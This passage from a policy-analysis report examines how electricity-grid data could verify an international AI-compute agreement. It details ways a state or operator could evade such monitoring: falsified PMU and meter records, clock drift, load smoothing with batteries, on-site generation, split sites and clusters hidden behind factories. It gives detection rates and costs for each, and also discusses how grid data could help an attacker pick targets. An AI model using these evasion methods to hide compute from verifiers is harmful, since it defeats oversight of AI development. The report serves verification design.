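Accuracy depends on the distance between sites. *Multifractal Characterization of Distribution Synchrophasors for Cybersecurity Defense of Smart Grids* (Cui, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports that most methods identify the source correctly more than 90% of the time when the sites are in different states or countries, and normally less than 90% when they are in the same state or city. The paper's own method reached 93% using 20-second fragments from seven sites in Queensland, Australia, most of them within 40 km of each other.

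An hour contains 180 such fragments, so at 93% accuracy an honest site would appear to be somewhere else about 13 times an hour. A verifier would have to judge a site on hours of data, which is practical when a training run lasts weeks. *Spatio-temporal synchrophasor data characterization* (2019) extends the idea to recordings that a forger has reversed or stretched in time.

These studies assume that the forger has corrupted only one or a few PMUs, which doesn't hold here. A state that controls all of them could replay the whole grid's records from the same week in June, and the readings would still agree with each other. It could also keep the data centre's live voltage and frequency and scale down only the current. The fingerprint comes from the frequency, so it would remain intact while the reported power fell from 100 MW to 40 MW.

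### Errors in the clock

A PMU measures angles against satellite time, so a wrong clock gives a wrong angle:

phase error in degrees = 360 · f · Δt

where f is the grid frequency and Δt is the error in seconds. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *CAST Technical Bulletin 010* (2025) works this out at about 0.022° per microsecond on a 60 Hz grid and 0.018° on a 50 Hz one.

The standard limit for a PMU in steady conditions is a total vector error of 1%. If the magnitude is perfect, the error comes entirely from the angle, and 1% corresponds to 0.01 radians, or 0.573°. At 60 Hz, that angle corresponds to a clock error of about 26.5 microseconds (0.573 / (360 × 60) seconds), and at 50 Hz to 31.8 microseconds, as in Goldstein's slides, *Time Synchronization in Electrical Power Transmission and Distribution Systems* (2018).

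A clock error does little to hide a site whose voltage and current come from the same PMU, because the error cancels out when power is calculated. It matters if the verifier infers the flow on a line from the angles at its two ends. On the example's short lines, which carry 100 MW per degree of angle difference, an error of 26.5 microseconds would misstate the flow by 57 MW, nearly all of the 60 MW the state wanted to hide. The PMU would still meet the 1% standard. On a long line that carries 10 MW per degree, the same error would misstate the flow by less than 6 MW. On short lines, a verifier should therefore measure the current directly instead of relying on angles.

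The PMU's own warnings offer partial protection. In *Revisiting GPS Spoofing in Phasor Measurement*, Kim, Noh and colleagues fed false satellite signals to commercial equipment. When the time changed suddenly, the receiver treated the signal as unreliable and the PMU marked its data as invalid. But a slow drift reached 500 microseconds, or 10.8° of phase, after 12 hours without setting off any alarm. An inspected state wouldn't need false satellite signals, since it owns the clocks and could change the time stamps in the file.

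A second PMU with a true clock would reveal the drift. In *Going Up Against Time*, Shepard, Humphreys and Fansler put two PMUs in the same room, measuring the same voltage, and gave only one of them authentic time. A timing error looks identical to an angle error in a single PMU's data, but comparing the two PMUs revealed it. An inspector could bring a portable PMU on a visit and make the same comparison.

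### Checks that the state doesn't control

The most practical outside check uses the grid's frequency. All the generators in a synchronous area turn in step, so the frequency in a hotel room in Florida follows nearly the same path as the frequency at a data centre in Virginia. That path depends on the second-to-second balance of generation and demand, and nobody can predict it in detail. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) also report frequency, so a verifier that records it at one wall socket can check any PMU data the state supplies from the same synchronous area. The comparison would immediately expose a week of June readings presented as October data.

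The University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge National Laboratory already run a network of recorders, FNET/GridEye, that measure frequency, phase angle and voltage at ordinary 120-volt outlets (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Grid-wide performance monitoring*). The network began with 12 recorders in 2005. *FNETVision*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, reports that 512 had been installed around the world by August 2017, of which 156 were sending data. Electronics360 (2026) reports 200 sensors in the United States and about 100 in other countries, and says that a new model, which measures voltage and current in finer detail, can also plug into a wall outlet.

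The network's operators have already found a false location by accident. A recorder in Caribou, in northern Maine, kept triggering an alarm suggesting that it had separated from the Eastern grid, which covers most of eastern North America. The operators compared its readings with those from the other North American grids and found that the readings matched Quebec's. The town's power came from the Canadian side, so the database entry was wrong. A verifier could use the same comparison to show that data supposedly from one grid came from another.

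Wang and colleagues also describe a recorder so noisy that it sent false reports of oscillations, and a month of its data showed the same fault. A verifier would therefore want at least two recorders in each synchronous area before accusing anyone. North America has four main areas, so eight recorders would cover it. Continental Europe is a single area, so a recorder in Portugal could test data from Poland. For China, the verifier would probably need recorders inside the country.

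A frequency recorder shows when and on which grid a record was made, but almost nothing about how much power a site used. The state also has the true frequency and can copy it into an otherwise invented record. Sudden losses of load reveal a little more. Judging by the July 2026 disconnection of data centres in Virginia, the loss of a 1,000 MW campus would move the frequency by roughly 0.024 Hz. If the verifier's recorder shows a jump like that and the state's records show no lost load of that size, the records are incomplete. The loss of a 100 MW site would move the frequency by only about 0.002 Hz, which would be easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

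Neighbouring countries' meters provide a check on the national total. Generation plus imports must equal demand plus exports and losses, and the operator across the border has its own readings of the imports and exports. In a small country that uses 1,000 MW on average, a 100 MW site left out of the data is a tenth of the total and hard to explain. In a country that uses 100,000 MW, an uncertainty in the losses equal to 1% of that use is enough to hide ten such sites. The check also requires a connected neighbour that reports honestly.

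Satellite evidence of power plant output can check the generation side of the same sum. Steam from cooling towers, warm water at an outfall and shrinking coal piles all indicate that a plant is running, and weather records give a fair estimate of what a wind or solar farm produced. These signs show whether a unit is on much more reliably than how much power it is producing. A 10% error in the estimate for a 600 MW unit is 60 MW, as large as the hidden load in the example. The evidence is therefore useful mainly when a state claims a unit was shut down on a day when a satellite photographed its steam.

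Neither check would expose the forgery that reassigns 60 MW from the data centre to the town, because it doesn't change the national total. To detect it, the verifier needs its own meter at or near the site. Kimpson and colleagues suggest clamping one around an input cable, which could be done at an existing data centre without replacing the utility's equipment.

| Falsification | What could expose it | What it would pass |
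|---|---|---|
| False label on a real load | Satellite images, trade records, a site visit; for a false claim of no training, a fast trusted meter | Every test of whether the readings are accurate |
| One site's reading altered alone | Residual test | Frequency recorder |
| Load removed consistently from all readings | Trusted meter; evidence of power plant output; border readings in a small country | Residual test; frequency recorder |
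| Load moved to other customers on paper | Trusted meter at the site; a check on the other customers | Residual test; border readings; power plant evidence |
| Whole grid's data replayed from another date | Frequency recorder | Residual test; comparison between PMUs |
| Live data borrowed from another site | Local frequency fingerprint; trusted meter at the site | Frequency recorder elsewhere on the grid |
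| Slow drift in a PMU's clock | Second PMU with a true clock | The PMU's own warning flag |

### Could a simulated grid pass?

The most ambitious forgery would be a complete false record. The state would start from the grid's real readings, subtract the covert clusters' demand, recalculate every flow with ordinary planning software, add realistic meter errors and keep the true frequency. This record would pass the residual test because it obeys the physics, and the frequency test because the frequency is real. With enough care, the state could also make it agree with neighbouring operators' readings at the border and with any fixed trusted meter whose location it knew. The study of secured PMUs also makes the pessimistic assumption that the attacker knows where they are.

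Falsifying grid data for years is harder than doing it once. The software producing the false data would have to account for every maintenance outage and every fault without error. Some of the people who run the grid would have to know about the falsification, and any of them might reveal it.

A verifier can make this forgery harder still by measuring at places the state can't predict. Suppose the operator commits to each day's records with a hash, as described earlier, and an inspector takes a portable meter to a randomly chosen substation that day. If the simulated record is wrong at half the grid's meters, five such checks have a 97% chance of finding at least one false reading.

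A state is less likely to be caught if its forgery is small and local. If it alters only 10 of 1,122 meters, as in the simulations by Liu and colleagues, 100 random checks would find at least one false reading only 59% of the time. The verifier would do much better to check substations that serve large, steady loads, however they are listed in the registry. At a relabelled site, a portable meter would always match the record, so the inspector should also look inside the building.

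## Accurate meters, altered loads

A developer or government that cannot falsify a meter can change the load behind it. It can disguise the power fluctuations of a training run, smooth them with batteries, generate its own power, spread the chips over many buildings or put them behind a factory's grid connection. The meter readings are still accurate, so seals, signatures and the residual test cannot detect the change. But all of these methods have drawbacks, and most leave traces in other data.

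### Disguising the rhythm of a training run

Kimpson and colleagues' detector follows the once-a-second rhythm of synchronous training. They tested it in simulations against an operator who knows exactly how it works and controls everything behind the meter, but can't tamper with the meter itself. They tried eight ways of reshaping the training schedule, at 46 settings in all, and kept the false-alarm rate at 1%.

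The detector caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of the settings. Five of the eight strategies hid nothing. In one of those, the main run shrank to as little as a fifth of the computing load while smaller training jobs took up the rest. Irregular pauses between iterations hid up to 24% of windows but increased the time per unit of training data by 159%. Longer pauses hid fewer windows (12%) and increased that time by 375%.

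Only one strategy hid many windows without slowing the chips down. In this strategy, the operator varies the amount of work in each iteration so widely that no steady rhythm forms. Its most extreme setting hid 55% of windows.

The operator pays for this in learning. A model improves a little after each iteration, and an iteration that uses more data improves it more, but with diminishing returns. Kimpson and colleagues use a standard formula for the progress that one iteration makes, as a share of the progress it would make with unlimited data:

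h(B) = B / (B + B_noise)

B is the number of small batches of data in an iteration, and B_noise, which depends on the model and the data, was measured at about 14. A normal iteration of 8 batches therefore makes 36% of the ideal progress and one of 64 batches makes 82%, so eight times the computing gives only 2.3 times the progress.

They then trained a small language model with and without the disguise. The extreme version needed 267% more computing to reach the same loss, a measure of the model's errors. Another version, which kept the average work per iteration at its normal level, hid up to 73% of windows and needed 93% more computing, or 81% more when they tuned the training settings for each schedule.

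Longer monitoring catches most of these attempts to hide. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long runs of each version and combined the evidence from successive windows. The detector flagged every run of the extreme version within six hours, although some triggered it in only 8 to 20% of windows. It flagged 44% of runs of the 73% version within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have escaped however long the monitoring lasted, because they triggered the detector hardly more often than an innocent site would.

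The runs that escaped detection had rhythms of roughly 0.9 to 1.3 iterations a second. The 87% is an average over rhythms drawn at random, so an operator who could choose the rhythm would probably escape detection more often.

On the 100 MW cluster from the earlier examples, a 93% penalty stretches a run that would normally use 10²⁶ operations from 38 days to 73. This is equivalent to losing about seven months of progress at the threefold yearly improvement in training methods that Scher and Thiergart cite. Most companies would consider that a heavy loss, but a government that thought the stakes were high enough might accept it.

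These penalties could be quite different for a frontier model. The test model had only 30 million parameters and trained on a single chip. The formula predicted a penalty of 163% where the experiment found 267%. Kimpson and colleagues tested the strategies one at a time, and they excluded runs that iterate outside the detector's frequency band or don't use synchronised iterations. All their power data is simulated, though they cite measurements by Gargiulo and Kulp on a real chip, where four other ways of hiding reduced the chip's speed by 28% to 69%.

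### Flattening the load with storage

Power smoothing is a more serious problem, and the simulations did not include storage large enough to flatten the load. A battery or a bank of capacitors can discharge while the chips compute and recharge while they communicate, which keeps the site's draw from the grid steady without slowing training. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the operator has to buy power electronics sized for the full swing in power, maintain storage that wears a little with every iteration, and pay for the energy lost in each cycle.

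The storage can be small. To hold the 100 MW cluster at its average of 90 MW, it has to supply 10 MW during the compute phase and absorb 20 MW during the communication phase. Each cycle moves about 1.9 kWh, a small fraction of what an electric car's battery holds. The difficulty is doing this 86,400 times a day, or about 2.6 million times in a 30-day run. If the storage loses 10% of the energy that passes through it, the loss is about 16 MWh a day, less than 1% of the site's consumption.

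Kimpson and colleagues reply that the verifier can move or add a meter between the storage and the chips, where the training rhythm is still intact. A meter on the storage would also work, since the storage has to charge and discharge at that rhythm to cancel it. If the storage sits inside the server racks, the meter has to move closer to the chips.

This reply works for a verifier with access to the site but not for one that relies on grid data, because the utility's instruments are at the point of interconnection, where they measure the load after the storage can smooth it. A rhythm in the PMU data would still be good evidence of a large synchronous load, but a flat trace would not show whether the site was training.

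Smoothing leaves the site's total energy use almost unchanged, so a verifier might fall back on that. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. The trouble is that the energy needed for one operation isn't fixed. It depends on the number format, the data, the chip's voltage and where the data is stored, all of which the operator controls. The operator can run the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy saved on hidden work, while the total still looks honest. The energy limit on hidden work, as a share of the machine's capacity, is

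β = [h · (r_hi − r_lo) + ΔE₀ / C_max] / r_cov

Here h is the share of capacity the declared work uses, r_hi and r_lo are the highest and lowest plausible energy use per declared operation, and r_cov is the lowest energy use per hidden operation. ΔE₀ is the uncertainty about overheads such as cooling, and C_max is the machine's capacity over the period. If declared work fills half the machine and uses between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy per operation, hidden work uses 0.8, and the overhead is known exactly, β is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 25%. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

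On A100 chips, hidden work came to 116% of capacity in the worst case. It can exceed 100% because hidden work in a simpler number format can run twice as fast as the declared work. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. If that share carried over to the 100 MW cluster, the hidden work could reach 10²⁵ operations in about nine days. The figure falls to 5.9% if the verifier can re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions, but these measures require far more access than a grid operator could provide.

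### Grid rules that require smoothing

Grid companies are starting to require large loads to smooth their power use, which would hide a training run. CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements* (2026) compares the limits other grid companies have set or proposed on swings in a large load's power use, and leaves California's limit undecided.

Grid companies have good reasons to limit power swings. According to PSEG Long Island's *Performance Requirements for Large Loads Connected to the LIPA System* (2026), which cover the Long Island Power Authority's grid in New York, repeated swings can set off oscillations in power generation equipment. PSEG Long Island's presentation of the rules adds that swings can twist the shafts of nearby generators back and forth until one fails. Grid companies are therefore unlikely to waive their limits to help an AI treaty.

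The table applies the limits to the 100 MW cluster. A 30% swing is 30 MW if all the site's power follows the training run, but about 21 MW if constant overhead and smaller background jobs use the shares of power that Kimpson and colleagues assumed in their simulations.

| Grid company | Limit | 30 MW swing | 21 MW swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Company | 10 MW over 4 to 6 seconds | Breaks it | Breaks it |
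| ERCOT (proposed) | 10 MW over 5 seconds | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| ATC and SPP | 25 MW over 5 seconds | Breaks it | Complies |
| LIPA | 10 MW, measured from the middle of the swing to its peak, in any two adjacent 0.1 Hz bands between 0.1 and 5 Hz; 20 MW for all the bands together | Breaks both (16.5 and 32 MW) | Breaks both (11.6 and 23 MW) |

The LIPA figures need a conversion, because its rule splits a swing into components at different frequencies. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, give the size of each component for a load that switches between two levels:

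A_n = (4P / nπ) · |sin(nπD)|

P is half the swing, D is the share of each cycle spent at the higher level, and n is the number of the component. With P = 15 MW and D = 2/3, the components are 16.5 MW at 1 Hz, 8.3 MW at 2 Hz, zero at 3 Hz, 4.1 MW at 4 Hz and 3.3 MW at 5 Hz. To comply, the site would have to cut its swing from 30 MW to about 18 MW. Some sites would have to cut much more, since Krajacic and colleagues also show a load that falls to half its rated power once a second.

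A permitted swing would still be easy to detect. A 10 MW swing on a 230 kV line changes the current by about 25 amps out of 251, and Dominion's engineers traced a swing of 10 to 15 MW with ordinary PMU data. Kimpson and colleagues also tested partial suppression of the rhythm. Removing half of it lowered the detection rate by at most 2 percentage points. Removing 90% or more lowered the rate to between 45% and 63% of windows at the frequencies where suppression was most effective. Cutting a swing from 30 MW to 10 MW removes two thirds of it, which is between those two cases. The detector flagged disguised runs within six hours even when it caught only 8 to 20% of windows, so a day of PMU data should be enough to detect a permitted swing.

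Alberta's limit is the exception because it allows a change of only 16 kW in any 100 milliseconds, so a once-a-second rhythm in the load could swing by no more than about 80 kW. On a 100 MW site, ordinary variation in cooling and other loads would probably hide a swing that small.

Elsewhere, a site that alters its load only enough to meet the legal limit remains visible, but altering it further can hide the site. This is unlikely to cost much more once the operator has bought most of the equipment. The equipment itself isn't suspicious, because the operator can truthfully say that the grid company required it.

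The LIPA rules also require disclosures that would be useful to a verifier. Owners must disclose any process that makes their demand cycle by more than 5% of the site's rated maximum within ten minutes, including the size, frequency and shape of the cycle. They must also describe material changes, including changes to computing algorithms, at least 60 days in advance. A treaty could require copies of these disclosures. However, they cover electrical behaviour but not its purpose, and a site that smooths its load completely may have nothing to disclose.

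### Power from the site's own generators

If the 100 MW cluster gets 60 MW from its own gas plant and the rest from the grid, its grid draw peaks at 40 MW, which suggests about 31,000 H100s instead of 77,000. The grid readings would probably still show the load's rhythm, because a turbine held at steady output doesn't follow a load that changes every second. The grid would supply most of the swing, so its readings would alternate between about 40 MW and 10 MW. Swings that deep would be a reason to ask what else was supplying the site.

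A registry can close part of this gap by recording what a site consumes as well as what it draws from the grid. The LIPA rules apply to any site designed to consume 20 MW or more, however much it generates for itself. PSEG Long Island gives one example of a site that consumes more than 20 MW but draws less than that from the grid. Owners report the consumption figure in megawatts, so a verifier could compare it with the metered draw and ask about the difference.

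Data centres already have enough backup generation to leave the grid in large numbers. In July 2024 a single fault in northern Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of data centre load to switch to backup power and stay off the grid for hours, Cheerla reports, and the July 2026 event involved about 3,800 MW. Interval data would show when a site left and returned, but not whether its chips kept working while it was away. A long absence would leave other evidence, because diesel generators supplying an average of 90 MW at 40% efficiency would burn about 540,000 litres a day, or 18 tanker loads.

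Some AI companies routinely generate much of their own power. In 2025 xAI ran much of its Colossus data centre in Memphis on gas turbines next to the building. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, counted 35 of them with a combined capacity of about 420 MW.

A site with no grid connection doesn't appear in grid data, so the verifier has to look at its fuel and heat. A gas plant supplying the 100 MW cluster would use roughly half a million cubic metres a day, so it would need a pipeline, whose operator also keeps records. Nearly all the energy in the fuel ends up as heat, so the site would give off about 225 MW, compared with 90 MW if the power came from elsewhere. The extra heat should make the site easier for infrared satellites to detect, although this doesn't apply to a site with its own hydroelectric or solar supply.

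Grid data can still help if a state diverts power from an existing station before it reaches the grid. The operator's records would show a 600 MW unit delivering only 500 MW, while satellites would show it running as usual. Satellite estimates with an error of 10% could just about reveal the missing 100 MW, but not a missing 10 MW.

### Many small sites

If a state split a banned run among 20 sites of 5,000 chips, as in the example from Scher and Thiergart, each site would draw about 6.5 MW, with swings of about 2 MW. That is below every limit in the table above, so the operator would not have to smooth the load, but nobody would require a fast recorder either. The detector could still work because it compares the rhythm with other variation in the same load, whatever the site's size. But the verifier would have to find all 20 sites and have a meter at each.

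One instrument elsewhere on the network can't replace those meters. Krajacic and colleagues show that the effects of two swinging data centres add up or partly cancel depending on their timing. At a point on the grid that responds equally to both, two equal swings of size A, offset by an angle φ, combine to

A · √(2 + 2 cos φ)

Two oscillations with the same frequency and amplitude A add up to one with amplitude 2A when they are in step, A when they are a third of a cycle apart, and zero when they are exactly opposed.

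The LIPA rules treat sites whose loads swing together as a group, even if they have separate grid connections. PSEG Long Island gives the example of two synchronised 15 MW sites, which count as one load. A treaty could adopt the same principle for registration. The Long Island rule covers only one utility's grid, so a developer could avoid it by placing the second site in another state.

A verifier might use failures recorded in ordinary interval data to identify sites that work together. If a fault at one site stops a tightly linked run, the chips at the other sites also go idle, and their loads dip in the same quarter-hour. Suppose the verifier has found one site and recorded five such dips, and an unrelated customer's load dips in 1% of quarter-hours. The chance that this customer matches all five is one in ten billion, so a search of 30,000 flat loads would almost certainly produce no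 false match. The verifier would have to exclude power cuts that affect a whole area. The operator could defeat the test by giving the idle chips dummy work, though it would have to pay for the electricity. Sites that exchange results only occasionally might also keep running through a fault elsewhere.

Smaller sites are harder to identify from power data. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container, with cooling equipment no different from that of an ordinary commercial building. Meter records can't identify a site that small, so finding the 100 containers needed for 10,000 chips would depend on tracking the chips.

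### Clusters behind a factory's connection

A factory with a large, steady load can hide a cluster's electricity use without an altered meter. If 10 MW of chips share a 300 MW connection with an aluminium smelter, the grid operator sees one customer. At 14 MWh per tonne, the smelter's 290 MW would make about 181,000 tonnes a year, and the whole site would appear to use 14.5 MWh per tonne, which is within the normal range for smelters. A 100 MW cluster next to a 300 MW smelter would raise the figure to 18.7 MWh, a third too high, and a verifier with accurate production figures would notice.

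PMU data could reveal the smaller cluster if the factory's own load is smooth enough. The 10 MW of chips would swing by up to 3 MW, or 1% of the connection's load. A modern smelter's power changes slowly, so a regular ripple at about one cycle a second could stand out. A steelworks with an electric arc furnace would hide the cluster much better, because the furnace's demand jumps by tens of megawatts from one second to the next.

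Grid rules may also miss these shared sites. PSEG Long Island can exempt a site whose load mixes many kinds of equipment if no single block reaches 20 MW. A computing block just below that limit could hold about 15,000 H100s and perform 10²⁵ operations in about 19 days.

Separate meters within a site would help. CAISO proposes phasor measurement units (PMUs) at every main transformer that serves a large computational load, with readings streamed to the transmission owner in real time. A cluster with its own transformer would have its own record, even if it shared a site with a factory. But the proposal covers only sites that the utility knows to be computational, so the owner of a smelter with a hidden cluster would have no duty to install PMUs.

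## Sovereignty objections and what states might accept

Separate meters within a factory site and records of every large connection would expose some of these evasions, but they are also the data a defence ministry would least want a rival to have. Koopmanschap and Barten left legal and sovereignty questions out of their comparison of proposals, but they concede that such questions might stop verification before any technical limit does.

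### What an enemy could do with grid data

On 23 December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations belonging to three Ukrainian electricity companies, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. They had spent at least six months inside the companies' networks. A year later, malware written to operate substation switches blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Since October 2022, Russia has also attacked Ukraine's substations and power stations with missiles and drones.

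An attacker who knows the network can do a lot of damage with a few attacks. In 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal FERC analysis, which found that losing nine of the 55,000 US substations on a hot day could cause a coast-to-coast blackout. The newspaper didn't name the nine, but FERC's acting chair still condemned it for publishing the finding.

The three-substation example from the section on falsified data shows how this works. The power station at A sends out 170 MW, 80 MW along the line to B and 90 MW along the line to C. If an enemy destroys the line from A to C, all 170 MW has to go along the line to B. If that line can safely carry only 150 MW, its protection switches it off, and one attack has cut off both the town and the data centre. To find such a line, the enemy needs the layout of the grid, the usual flows and the limits of the lines. Wide-area PMU data would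 supply the flows and most of the layout.

Governments already suspect each other of collecting this information. In February 2024 American security agencies warned that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into the networks of US infrastructure companies, including energy companies, so that they could disrupt services in a crisis. Some had been there for at least five years. Dragos, a security firm, later reported that the same group had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small Massachusetts utility and taken data about the layout of its grid. China denies involvement, and in October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that supplies China's official time, which power companies depend on.

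A treaty would give a hostile state better grid data than it could get by theft. Stolen data is patchy and goes out of date, whereas a treaty would supply a complete copy and keep it current. Anyone outside the agreement would also have a reason to steal the verifier's archive.

Some proposals give states more reason to object to sharing grid data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes gathering AI chips into declared facilities, partly so that other countries could disable them more easily if a state broke the rules. Details of how each facility gets its power would make disabling them easier still.

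States have given rivals lists of targets before. Under START I, the two sides exchanged the coordinates of their declared strategic arms. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. But those lists identify individual sites, not the networks that keep a whole country running. The draft treaty suggests an early pledge by the United States and China not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids. Such a pledge would help, but utilities would still keep their defences in place.

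### What meters show about bases and weapons laboratories

Intelligence agencies used electricity data to study weapons programmes in the 1950s. In 1958 a Soviet magazine printed a photograph of the control room that ran the Urals power grid. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA officer, later described in the agency's journal how an American utility engineer used that photograph, along with other reports, to work out which lines fed the region's atomic plants and how much power the plants used.

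Older uranium enrichment plants used enormous amounts of electricity. Modern centrifuges need far less, but military computing now needs much more. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California simulates nuclear weapons on El Capitan, a supercomputer that draws about 30 MW and has about 44,000 accelerator chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at AI arithmetic. It could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a week, so an AI agreement could hardly exclude it. But frequent readings from a meter on its power supply would show a foreign government when the laboratory was running large simulations, and for how long.

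Grid data also reveals activity at ordinary military bases. Warships in port usually take electricity from the shore, so if three ships that draw 2 MW each leave a naval base, its load falls by 6 MW that day.

Deleting secret customers from the records doesn't hide them. If a substation delivers 80 MW, its listed customers use 62 MW, and about 2 MW is lost, then an unlisted customer is drawing about 16 MW. Malaysia's utility uses the same subtraction to find illegal cryptocurrency miners. To hide a military base, a state would also have to withhold the substation's total, and then nobody could check any other customer on that substation.

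### Who gives up most

American authorities publish hourly demand for each grid area and the hourly output of most fossil fuel power stations. European operators publish the output of every generating unit of 100 MW or more with a five-day delay. China publishes mostly monthly totals. A nationwide exchange of electricity records would therefore require China to disclose more new information than the United States, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for something in return.

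An exchange limited to AI sites would reverse this. According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI, a research group, China has only about 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. American companies own most of the others, so they would supply most of the readings. States might accept a deal that combined the two kinds of data more readily than a deal on either alone, because each side would give up something the other wanted.

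Other countries object to unequal access. Under the draft treaty, a technical body collects the declarations and monitoring data and must pass all of it, unfiltered, to the United States and China. India or France would be handing its records to two foreign powers' intelligence services, with no right to see all of the American and Chinese records.

### Secrecy and data-export law

Section 215A of the US Federal Power Act, added in 2015, lets FERC and the Department of Energy exempt information from freedom of information requests by designating it critical electric infrastructure information. FERC's rules cover engineering and design details that could help someone plan an attack, but not information that simply gives a facility's general location. A registry of data centres would therefore mostly fall outside the rules, while network models and PMU channel lists would probably be covered.

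The same section lets FERC arrange voluntary sharing with other bodies it considers appropriate, and requires it to develop protocols for sharing with Canada and Mexico. FERC could arguably include an international verifier in this sharing without a new law. But section 215A does not oblige utilities to share information with anyone. Congress would have to create that obligation and override the state confidentiality laws that protect customers' records. It would also have to authorise officials to pass on companies' trade secrets, which is otherwise a crime.

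China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, has three articles that matter here:

- Article 21 sets up a protected category of "important data", which ministries and regions define in catalogues, and a stricter category of core data that concerns national security and the lifelines of the economy.
- Article 31 governs the export of important data. For operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes energy companies, it applies the Cybersecurity Law, under which they must store the data in mainland China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad.
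- Article 36 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval. The authorities are to handle such requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity.

A company that breaks the export rules can be fined up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. But China might have to amend very little, since Article 36 of the Data Security Law already provides for treaties, and a verifier might not count as a law enforcement body. The main change would be to replace case-by-case assessments with a standing approval. The bigger obstacle is China's 2023 Foreign Relations Law, which bars the state from applying a treaty in a way that harms sovereignty or national security. Beijing could use it to stop sharing the data at any time. Data about military sites would need separate permission, because the Data Security Law leaves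 military data to the Central Military Commission.

In the European Union, the 2019 Electricity Directive requires grid operators to keep commercially sensitive information confidential unless they have a legal duty to disclose it. A new EU regulation could create that duty, but it could not easily cover military sites. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. All 27 members would have to agree to amend that article, so it would be more realistic for each government to promise separately not to invoke it for the data covered by an AI agreement.

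### Narrower exchanges and the cheating they allow

The simplest concession is to share data only from declared sites. The largest AI data centres are already public knowledge, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that intelligence services can probably locate sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Power readings from such a site would therefore give a rival little new information for targeting it. The drawback is that a state could comply at its declared sites while training AI at an undeclared one, which the shared data wouldn't reveal.

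Delaying the data protects ship movements and market-sensitive information. It does little against an enemy choosing targets, since substations stay in the same place for decades. It also lets a violator finish any training run shorter than the delay before the verifier sees the first readings from it.

Withholding network maps causes few problems when a state shares data from only a single meter at a declared site. But without the maps, the verifier can't run the residual test, and the state can leave out a second line into the data centre. If the state also shares wide-area PMU data, withholding the maps is pointless, because anyone with the angles and line flows for the whole country could work out most of the numbers in H, the table that describes the grid. In the three-substation example, the angle between A and C is 0.9° and the flow is 90 MW, so the line carries 100 MW per degree,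 which is one of the numbers in H.

Military sites will probably have to be exempt, so the important question is how large the exemption can be. The cap has to apply to all exempt sites together, because a state could link them for one training run. The table shows how much computing capacity would reach each proposed ban's threshold in exactly a year, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and draws 1.3 kW. The total exemption would have to be smaller than this.

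| Training banned above | H100s that reach it in a year | Power they draw |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 79 | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 790 | 1 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 10 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 79,000 | 100 MW |

With about 44,000 chips, El Capitan alone would use up more than half of the exemption under the loosest ban and would exceed the exemption under every other ban. Chips three years newer would cut every power figure to about a quarter of its current value.

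The cap is also hard to enforce. A base that uses 40 MW for other purposes could add 10 MW of chips, and a verifier that saw only the total couldn't tell the chips from a new hangar or radar. Inspectors would have to see the computing equipment at least once. The draft treaty allows lighter, more automated checks at sensitive sites, with fewer foreign inspectors, rather than exemptions. It acknowledges that other parties might think this unfair.

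Reciprocal sharing gives each state a reason to protect the other's data, because a state that leaks its rival's records can expect the same in return. But the same rules would produce less reliable evidence from China than from the United States. A false American record would have to agree with published hourly figures and withstand scrutiny from journalists and in lawsuits, while a false Chinese record would face far fewer outside checks. A state that was cheating could also use reciprocity to stop the monitoring, by accusing the other side of a leak, suspending the exchange and finishing a training run before the dispute was settled. The agreement should therefore keep the verifier's own meters transmitting during any dispute.

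### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What it would catch | What it would reveal | How a state could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of registries | Little by itself, but it creates specific claims to check | Little: names, places and sizes, mostly visible already | Very easily, by omitting a site or giving a false use |
| Meters at declared sites | Training at a site that declared none; use above a declared limit | A moderate amount: how busy each site is and when runs start and stop | With difficulty if the verifier owns the meter, though storage or on-site generators can disguise the load |
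| Records of all large connections | Some undeclared sites of about 10 MW or more; few at 1 MW; none off the grid | A lot: the size and working pattern of factories, ports and bases | Easily for a government, by relabelling a load or moving it to other customers on paper |
| Wide-area PMU data | Very little, because a site's rhythm fades within a few substations | The most: the grid's layout, flows and weak points | With difficulty if the verifier has outside checks, but a careful simulation could pass |

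Of the four types of data, wide-area PMU data would reveal the least about AI and give a rival the most useful targeting information. No government should be expected to share it, and a verifier has little reason to ask for it.

Meters at declared sites offer the best trade-off between disclosure and verification. They reveal roughly what the local utility already knows, and they give hard evidence about specific claims. A sealed detector that sends only a yes or no would reveal even less. Registries require so little of states that there is no reason to leave them out, and metering requires a list of sites anyway.

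Searching all large grid connections is the hardest of the four options to decide on, because it is the only one with much chance of finding an undeclared site and also the one Chinese security officials would probably oppose most. As a compromise, each state could run an agreed search of its own records once, when the agreement begins, and give the verifier only the list of suspect sites.

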